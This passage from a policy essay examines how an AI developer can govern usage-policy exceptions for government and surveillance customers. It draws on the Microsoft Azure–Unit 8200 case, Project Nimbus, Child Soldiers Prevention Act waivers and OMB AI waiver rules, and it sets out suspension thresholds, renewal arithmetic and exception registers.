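On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. It said that its standard terms prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

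On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" for only one unit of the defence ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The services included cloud storage and AI.

Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. The review found evidence supporting parts of the press report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, according to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025).

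A cloud company's billing and account records can show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which other services it buys, but not whether the files are phone calls or whose calls they are. Journalists supplied those details from their own sources, and Microsoft's records made their account more credible. A developer that cannot read an agency's prompts could likewise compare the agency's cloud bill with the number of analysts its exception covers.

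Microsoft acted 50 days after the first article, which is fairly quick for a legal review but too slow to secure evidence. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

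The suspension therefore ended Microsoft's part in the storage but may have done little to stop the surveillance. The EFF, a digital rights group, still welcomed the suspension as a positive step. A company can reasonably refuse to take part in an abuse even if another supplier will do so, but it should not assume that its refusal has protected anyone.

### What Google can restrict under Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. An internal Google report warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how its software was used, according to The Intercept (2025). The report added that Google was "not permitted to restrict" which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency, moved to the cloud.

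Under Nimbus, the customers could use the services for any reason that did not violate the law applying to them, and Israel had exclusive legal jurisdiction over the project. In effect, this was an "any lawful use" clause that the customer's own courts would interpret.

Google's public account is more reassuring. The company says that Nimbus covers government ministries' work on its commercial cloud, that the ministries agree to its acceptable use policy, and that the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministries accept the policy but the contract limits what Google can do when they break it. The EFF says neither Google nor Amazon has substantively answered its questions about how they keep their human rights commitments.

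Israel also negotiated protection against outside interference. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders*, report that it asked Google and Amazon to agree to use a secret code. A customer this careful is unlikely to grant a right of suspension after signing, so a developer should negotiate that right before it supplies the model and check that no other term overrides it.

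### A graduated procedure

An exception can stop automatically once someone confirms a breach, as it does under the terms in the ransomware example. The developer also needs a procedure for when it only suspects one. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Step | When to take it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | On the day of a credible report | Orders the agency to stop deleting records, and copies its own billing and account records |
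| Query | Within one working day | Sends written questions and asks for the relevant warrants, with five working days to reply |
| Narrow | If the reply is late or leaves a serious doubt | Removes the users, data or tools under suspicion |
| Suspend | If serious misuse may be continuing, or the agency withholds records | Stops the whole exception for up to 30 days, but leaves ordinary permitted uses running |
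| Withdraw | If a serious breach is more likely than not, or the records are still missing after 30 days | Ends the exception and requires a new application for any future one |
| Transition | If stopping at once would endanger someone | Lets a named task continue under supervision until a fixed date |

Preserving records comes before questioning the customer because a question warns the customer that it is under suspicion. In the Microsoft case, a newspaper article gave that warning. If the agency seals its log each week, it cannot secretly rewrite older entries, but it could still delete them. The exception should also give auditors permission, from the start, to read the log. NSO has to ask for that permission after an allegation, when a guilty customer has most reason to refuse.

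The steps can be quick and don't always have to happen in sequence. If a log shows an agency using the model to locate a journalist's sources, the developer should suspend the exception the same day.

The evidence needed for a suspension depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that misuse is continuing, *H* the harm it would do during the suspension period, and *C* the harm from suspending an innocent customer for that long. Suspension has the lower expected cost when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or:

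*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a police force has permission to search location data. If misuse would do four units of harm and a mistaken suspension would do one, the developer should suspend the exception when it thinks misuse is more than 20% likely. For a system that is helping to find hostages, a mistaken suspension might do nine units of harm and misuse only one, which raises the threshold to 90%. Narrowing the exception is often the better choice in such cases, because legitimate work can continue and a mistake does less harm.

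**Secret evidence.** A developer may have to prove a breach without revealing how it detected the breach. WhatsApp faced this problem with the spyware maker NSO. In October 2025, a US judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. WhatsApp later accused NSO of doing so again and asked the judge to hold it in contempt. She refused in October 2026 because WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence". She said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it provided (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

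In the Dubai case, Marczak also kept one of his detection methods out of open court, but the judge only had to decide what was more likely than not. An exception should use that lower standard, because the customer risks losing only a special permission, not its liberty. It should also let a referee with a security clearance see the developer's evidence in private.

**Notice to an oversight body.** The developer should notify a court, inspector general or legislative committee when it suspends an exception, without waiting for a final decision. Unlike a company, these bodies can act against the officials responsible. In December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus spyware, years after the surveillance and under a different government.

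The Polish case also shows why notifying one body may not be enough. The justice minister alleges that the former national prosecutor personally requested surveillance of an opposition lawyer and received weekly reports on his private conversations. If that is true, a notice to the national prosecutor's office at the time would have gone to the person who had requested the surveillance. The exception should name two bodies that answer to different people. The agency should also agree in advance that the developer may send them classified details through a secure channel.

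### When sudden withdrawal could endanger people

NSO's report quotes an unnamed western European customer whose citizen had been kidnapped. The customer said it could not intervene without harming the hostages until it used Pegasus to access the kidnappers' phones. NSO chose the testimonial to defend its product, and outsiders cannot check it, but the situation is realistic. NSO's kill switch disconnects the system from every phone it is monitoring. If NSO had used the switch that week because another operator on the same system was spying on a journalist, the rescuers would have lost their information too.

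Sudden withdrawal is most dangerous when people rely on the model from hour to hour and the agency has no tested replacement. An airbase might be using the model to intercept drones, or police might be halfway through copying the only keys that can unlock a hospital's files. Withdrawal is much safer when the model helps with work that can wait, such as building a database of suspects.

The agency has a reason to exaggerate the danger of losing access immediately. Before the developer allows a transition, it should require the agency to identify a specific operation and the people at risk, and the inspector general or another outsider should confirm the claim. During the transition, the agency should take on no new targets, and someone outside the unit should read the log every day. Any extension should require a new decision, as with an emergency permission.

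On day 25 of the ransomware case, the police are six hours from recovering the keys when auditors discover that an analyst has been opening patients' records. The developer could block that analyst immediately and let two others finish copying the keys while an inspector watches. The permission would then end, as the exception requires. A strict reading of the breach term would stop all the work at once, so the drafters should write this short transition into the term from the beginning.

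A transition period can also endanger people. If an agency is using a model to find dissidents, every extra day may lead to more arrests, so the abusive use itself should never get a transition period.

Stopping the model does not recover what the agency has already learned. NSO says customer confidentiality normally prevents it from giving victims any information, although it did send a warning in the Dubai case. An exception should let the developer or the oversight body warn anyone who faces a serious threat to their safety.

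### Why a threat to withdraw may be weak

A customer will fear withdrawal only if withdrawal would deprive it of something important. In a hypothetical example, an agency values a developer's model at 100 units a year and the best rival at 95, with switching costs of three units. If the developer withdrew the model, the agency would lose eight units in the first year. If the developer detects misuse half the time, the expected penalty is four units, and the agency would still gain from any abuse it values at more than that. With no rival available, the agency would lose all 100 units, and the expected penalty would be 50.

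Unit 8200 was apparently in the first position, since it could plan a move to Amazon. The Pentagon was in between when it broke with Anthropic. It had other suppliers, but it depended on Claude enough to threaten to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it.

The threat of termination is weaker still if the customer runs the model on its own machines. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude it had already deployed for the Pentagon, so ending the contract would not by itself have stopped anyone from using them. In that situation, a right to terminate gives the developer a legal claim, but the agency may keep using the model while the two sides argue over it.

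Customers may also doubt that a developer will give up the revenue. NSO's six suspensions and terminations cost it an average of $9.5 million each. A young company with one very large government contract would find it much harder to act, and the customer would know that. The developer can make its threat more believable by giving the decision to the review panel and telling investors in advance that it may lose the revenue.

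A developer that cannot switch a model off can still refuse to supply new versions, withdraw its engineers and stop fixing faults. These measures take effect slowly, but a model that leads its rivals today may be well behind them in a year. But the developer should not withhold security fixes, because hackers could exploit the flaws and steal data about people who had nothing to do with the customer's breach of the terms.

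## Keeping exceptions from replacing the rule

A developer can review every exception carefully and still end up with a prohibition that hardly restricts governments. Suppose its policy forbids tracking people without their consent, and a review panel makes an easily defended exception that lets one police force search phone-location data for a kidnapped child. A second force asks for the same permission and gets it, because refusing would look arbitrary. A year later the reviewers renew both permissions, since they have new requests waiting and no complaints on file. The first force asks to add runaway teenagers, then missing witnesses. Other agencies notice that requests about missing people succeed, and begin to describe ordinary searches for suspects that way. By now the police forces pay the developer enough that it would be reluctant to lose them, and a rival that accepts "any lawful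 use" would readily replace it.

Nobody in this invented case approved the routine tracking of suspects. The first approval set a precedent that made the second request hard to refuse, and the panel's records probably made refusing even harder. If a panel keeps records of the requests it approved but not of those it refused, every precedent it can find will favour the next applicant.

### The Child Soldiers Prevention Act

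Under the Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008, the State Department lists governments whose forces recruit or use child soldiers, or that support armed groups that do. For the next fiscal year, listed governments may not receive several kinds of US military aid or buy US weapons commercially. The president can waive all or part of the ban in the national interest, and presidents have done so for more than a decade.

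Presidents have waived the U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act for almost all the arms sales and aid it covers. *Data and Trends*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that tracks the law, estimates that waivers let through more than $7 billion over 14 years, about 97% of the total, while the law stopped a little over $200 million. The center's *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act* counts nearly $1 billion authorised and about $35 million withheld in the first five years. Fletcher and Stohl's *Waiving Away the Problem* puts the share waived at about 94% under President Obama, 97% in President Trump's first term and 99% in President Biden's first years.

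The number of governments that received waivers gives a milder impression. Becker's *From Opponent to Ally* covers the first years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023) covers the more recent ones. Human Rights Watch's *Obama Still Arms Governments Using Child Soldiers* (2015) and commentaries by the Stimson Center cover some of the years in between.

| Year of list | Governments listed | Full or partial waivers | Sums, where available | Source |
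|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 4 | – | Becker |
| 2011 | 6 | 3 | About $1.3 million withheld from the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Becker |
| 2015 | 8 | 4 | More than $161 million allowed | Stimson Center, Human Rights Watch |
| 2017 | 8 | 5 | Nearly $140 million allowed; $375,000 of training withheld from Congo | Stimson Center |
| 2019 | 11 | 7 | All planned aid allowed | Stimson Center |
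| 2021 | 15 | 9 | – | Congressional Research Service |
| 2022 | 12 | 5 | More than $57 million allowed by April 2023 | Congressional Research Service for the counts; Congressional Research Service's 2023 update for the sum |
| 2023 | 17 | 8 | – | Congressional Research Service |

In 2023 more governments went without a waiver than received one, but the Congressional Research Service points out that those without one are often governments to which the United States had planned to give little or no aid. The four without a waiver in 2019 were Iran, Myanmar, Sudan and Syria, none of which received US military aid anyway.

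Partial waivers can mislead in the same way. Human Rights Watch's *US Stops Funding Some Militaries Using Child Soldiers* (2022) welcomed the first year in which the White House gave no full waivers. That tightened the policy on paper, but a partial waiver has the same practical effect as a full one if it covers every programme the recipient government expects to use.

The 97% figure has weaknesses too. The Stimson Center calls its sums approximations, and for arms sales it counts what officials authorised, which may exceed what was delivered. Officials may also drop plans for aid that they expect the law to block, and the total would miss that money. Rachel Stohl, who co-wrote *Waiving Away the Problem*, had also helped lead the campaign for the law. The law probably stopped somewhat more than the estimate shows, but the true figure is likely still high.

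### Did the waivers keep leverage?

When President Obama issued the first waivers in 2010, the White House said that naming the four governments had put them "on notice," and it promised to work with them for a year and then reassess. In a memo reported by Common Dreams (2010), the White House argued that cutting off their militaries would make it harder to get them to stop recruiting children. By this reasoning, a supplier that cuts off a customer loses its influence over that customer.

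Some evidence supports this. Chad signed a UN plan to end its use of child soldiers in June 2011, and South Sudan signed one in March 2012. Chad had a waiver at the time, and the law did not yet apply to South Sudan. According to Becker, UN officials said that US pressure had contributed in both cases. But the State Department took Chad off the list in 2012, despite reports that children remained in its forces, and put it back in 2013.

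Congo is a better case for withholding. In 2011 the administration held back military financing until Congo met benchmarks that included signing a UN plan and letting UN inspectors into its bases, but it let military training continue. In 2012 it announced that it would keep withholding the financing, and Congo signed within five days, according to Fletcher and Stohl. They add that recruitment has since fallen significantly. The timing suggests that withholding helped, although the UN and others were also pressing Congo.

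Fletcher and Stohl also credit the law with helping to end Rwanda's support for M23, a rebel group that used children. Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker* records only $1,464 in arms sales denied to Rwanda under the law. The public signal may have mattered more than the money, but M23 surrendered after a crushing military offensive, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

Somalia received waivers ten years in a row, which allowed more than $2 billion in military assistance, according to Human Rights Watch. It had no reason to expect a refusal, and in 2021 the UN still documented 135 cases of child recruitment by Somali soldiers and police. Somalia was fighting an insurgency, and a collapse of its army might have been worse for children. That is a reason to continue some aid, but by the tenth waiver it is hard to argue that the arrangement gave Somalia an incentive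 to stop recruiting children.

The administration also had a milder option. Human Rights Watch (2010) and other groups pointed out that the law already allowed training and nonlethal supplies for governments that were taking reasonable steps to demobilise children. Many of the programmes the White House wanted to protect could have continued under that exception, which required evidence of progress.

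The Congo approach is the one for a developer to copy. The developer can approve the part of a request that is already safe and hold back the rest until the customer meets a specific benchmark, such as giving auditors access to the logs. If the developer instead grants the full exception in the hope of later improvement, the customer has little to gain by improving.

### When a condition becomes a formality

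Congress tried to tighten the waivers in an amendment that became law in January 2019. The president must now certify that a government is taking "effective and continuing steps to address the problem of child soldiers" before waiving the ban. The State Department must also report each year on the waivers, the reasons for them, and the amounts provided and withheld, according to the Stimson Center's *About CSPA*.

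In *Presidential Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, Biden (2024) waived the ban in part for six governments, and for Russia "solely" for arms licences connected with the International Space Station. He also certified that the governments of "the above countries" were taking effective steps on child soldiers, which, read literally, includes Russia. Allowing the space station licences was sensible, but to do it the president had to sign an unrelated statement about child soldiers. Officials who routinely sign such statements will take the next one less seriously.

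Governments can also escape a rule without a waiver. Afghanistan stayed off the list until 2019, although its forces had long recruited children. The State Department argued that the law did not cover those responsible, and Congress had to widen the definition to include them. Officials also pushed to list Saudi Arabia in 2019 over children fighting in Yemen, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo overruled them, according to Fletcher and Stohl. Neither omission would have appeared in a count of waivers. A developer can similarly rule that a use was never prohibited, so it should record those rulings alongside its exceptions.

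### Waivers of federal AI safeguards

US civilian agencies have a closer parallel in their own AI rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. It set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and give affected people a way to appeal.

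An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system only after concluding in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency had to keep a central record of its waivers, reassess each one every year and whenever conditions changed significantly, tell the budget office within 30 days of granting or revoking one, and publish a summary with the justification.

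These terms are better than those for the child-soldiers waivers because each decision covers one system and one safeguard instead of a whole country. The central record and the 30-day notice are worth copying.

The memorandum's waiver process also has familiar weaknesses. The official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system. A yearly reassessment is weaker than an expiry date, because a waiver stays in force if nobody reviews it. An agency could also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system was not high-impact, so a published count of zero waivers would be of little use without a count of those decisions. The memorandum also did not cover national security systems, where a developer would face many of its hardest requests.

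### The arithmetic of renewal

Renewals can affect the size of an exceptions programme more than new approvals do. Suppose a panel grants *N* new exceptions a year, each lasting a year, and renews a share *r* of those that expire. This year's grants contribute *N* to the number in force. Last year's contribute *N* × *r*, those from the year before *N* × *r*², and so on. The total approaches:

*N* / (1 − *r*)

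With 40 new exceptions a year, the number in force tends towards 400 if the panel renews 90% of existing exceptions each year, and towards 80 if it renews half.

| Year | In force if the panel renews 90% | In force if it renews half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 164 | 78 |
| 10 | 261 | 80 |
| Long run | 400 | 80 |

The panel approves the same number of new requests in both columns. Small changes near 100% greatly affect the long-run total, which is 800 at 95% and grows without limit at 100%.

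A high renewal rate also adds to reviewers' workload. The earlier staffing estimate allowed 15 hours for each renewal. With 400 exceptions in force, each up for renewal every year, reviews take 6,000 hours a year, or four full-time reviewers. That is more than the 5,010 hours estimated for the entire process. An office without those reviewers will be tempted to renew exceptions without reading the files, which pushes the renewal rate higher.

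The formula assumes that every exception has the same chance of renewal, which is unlikely. Suppose that half of the 40 are one-off jobs that always end after a year, and that the panel renews 95% of the rest each year. The long-run total is 420, and the overall renewal rate is still about 90%, but 400 of the 420 are exceptions with a 95% chance of renewal. A developer should therefore publish how old its exceptions are as well as how many it renews.

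### Safeguards and what they cost

An exception should lapse at its end date unless the customer applies again and shows what the use achieved, what the auditors found and why permitted tools still can't meet the need. At least one reviewer should be new to the case. This process takes reviewers' time and may interrupt good work, but opening the review 60 days before expiry makes an interruption less likely.

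A cap on the number of exceptions in force makes the panel choose between old and new ones. With 40 new exceptions a year, a cap of 80 forces the panel to end half of the existing ones each year, while a cap of 160 lets it renew three-quarters. But a hard cap can block an excellent request because weaker ones were approved first, and it encourages agencies to bundle several projects into one application. A softer cap works better. When the number in force under any rule passes the limit, the developer's board must either explain publicly why the rule needs so many exceptions or instruct the panel to reduce them.

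If the panel has granted substantially the same exception three times, the developer should propose a change to the usage policy, invite comments, and then either adopt the change or stop granting the exception. The space station licences are a good candidate. The Biden administration allowed them in 2023 and 2024, the Trump administration did so on the same terms in 2026, and Congress could write a narrow exemption into the law so that nobody has to certify anything about Russia. But a permanent exemption is also open to customers the panel would have refused, so some repeated exceptions should stay exceptions, particularly where the customer's identity is the main risk. The developer should then explain why it is not changing the policy.

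The developer can cap the share of its revenue that comes from customers with exceptions, and withhold contract values from the review panel. A cap could mean turning down profitable work, and a young company may not be able to afford a low one. The developer should at least tell its board when a single customer with an exception accounts for more than, say, 10% of revenue, because the panel's independence will be under the most pressure then.

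### What the exception register should record

An exception register is the developer's record of every request, decision, condition, renewal and withdrawal. Without one, nobody can apply the safeguards above, because enforcing a cap requires a count, and changing a rule depends on someone noticing the third similar request.

| What the register records | What the developer publishes each year |
|---|---|
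| Every request, including those returned or withdrawn before a decision | Totals approved, refused, returned and withdrawn, for each prohibition |
| Rulings that a use needed no exception | The number, with anonymised examples |
| The reasons for each decision, and the earlier decisions it relied on | Summaries of decisions that set a new precedent |
| The date of first approval and every renewal | The number in force, and how many are more than three years old |
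| Every change to users, purpose or conditions | How many exceptions became wider and how many narrower |
| Breaches, suspensions and withdrawals | Totals, including cases still unresolved |
| The customer's share of revenue | The combined share for all customers with exceptions, as a range |

The register should include refusals because the panel can use them as precedents too. Recording them also lets reviewers spot an agency that keeps rewording a request until it passes. Reviewers should compare what each version would let the agency do, because an applicant who has learned which phrases work can reword the entire request without changing the plan.

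The register would be a valuable target for spies, because it lists what governments cannot do with ordinary tools. The developer can leave classified details on the customer's network and hold only a reference number, the rule affected and the dates. Publishing refusals might also discourage agencies from applying if they fear embarrassment. Publishing only totals, without names, should prevent that unless the developer has very few customers.

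A developer should publish its report after the year closes and correct earlier figures when they change. The State Department has to report its child-soldiers figures in the middle of the fiscal year, but officials commit much of the aid near the end, so the official totals miss a large part of it. The Stimson Center had to piece together its estimates from budget documents and sales reports.

### Signs of erosion that outsiders can see

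Late publication is an easy sign to check. The State Department had to publish its 2025 child-soldiers list by 30 June 2025 but released it on 19 February 2026, according to the Stimson Center. The waivers were due by the end of September but appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 6 March, more than five months into the fiscal year they governed. The next annual trafficking report, where the list normally appears, came out on 8 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026). An overworked office may miss a deadline innocently, but the delay still keeps outsiders from challenging the decision until they can see it.

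Another sign is that a less senior person starts approving exceptions. In August 2025, President Trump gave the waiver power to the secretary of state in the Federal Register's *Delegation of Authority Under Section 404(c) of the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2025). There is a practical case for this, since the secretary's department compiles the list and knows the countries, but requiring the president's signature makes a waiver harder to get, which discourages weak requests. A developer would lose the same check if it moved approvals from its panel to an account manager.

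A waiver's scope can also widen from one renewal to the next. In 2024 Libya's waiver covered training, peacekeeping, some Pentagon support, and arms licences for transport aircraft and their parts. Its 2026 waiver lifted the ban in full. Syria, which had no waiver in 2024, received a broad partial one in 2026, though it had a new government by then. Somalia's waiver narrowed, no longer covering military education and training. Finding these changes requires comparing the texts line by line, because a count of waivers doesn't show them.

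Readers can apply the same method to a developer by comparing archived copies of its usage policy. If a prohibition gains a qualifier such as "mass" or "unauthorised" soon after a large government contract, the developer should explain why. Readers can also compare the agencies named in public procurement records with the exceptions the developer reports. If 30 police forces have bought a model and the developer reports no exceptions or rulings on surveillance, either the forces are using it only for office work or the register is incomplete.

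The approval rate is a poor measure of how strict a developer is. A strict developer may approve 95% of requests because agencies drop the hopeless ones, as applicants do in export licensing. A lax developer could report 60% by refusing agencies that had little use for the permission, much as presidents denied waivers to governments that were due no aid. It could also refuse a request in March and approve a reworded version in May, which would count as one refusal and one approval even though the agency got what it wanted. To tell the two developers apart, a reader would need to know what the refused agencies wanted, how many came back, and what the developer eventually let them do.
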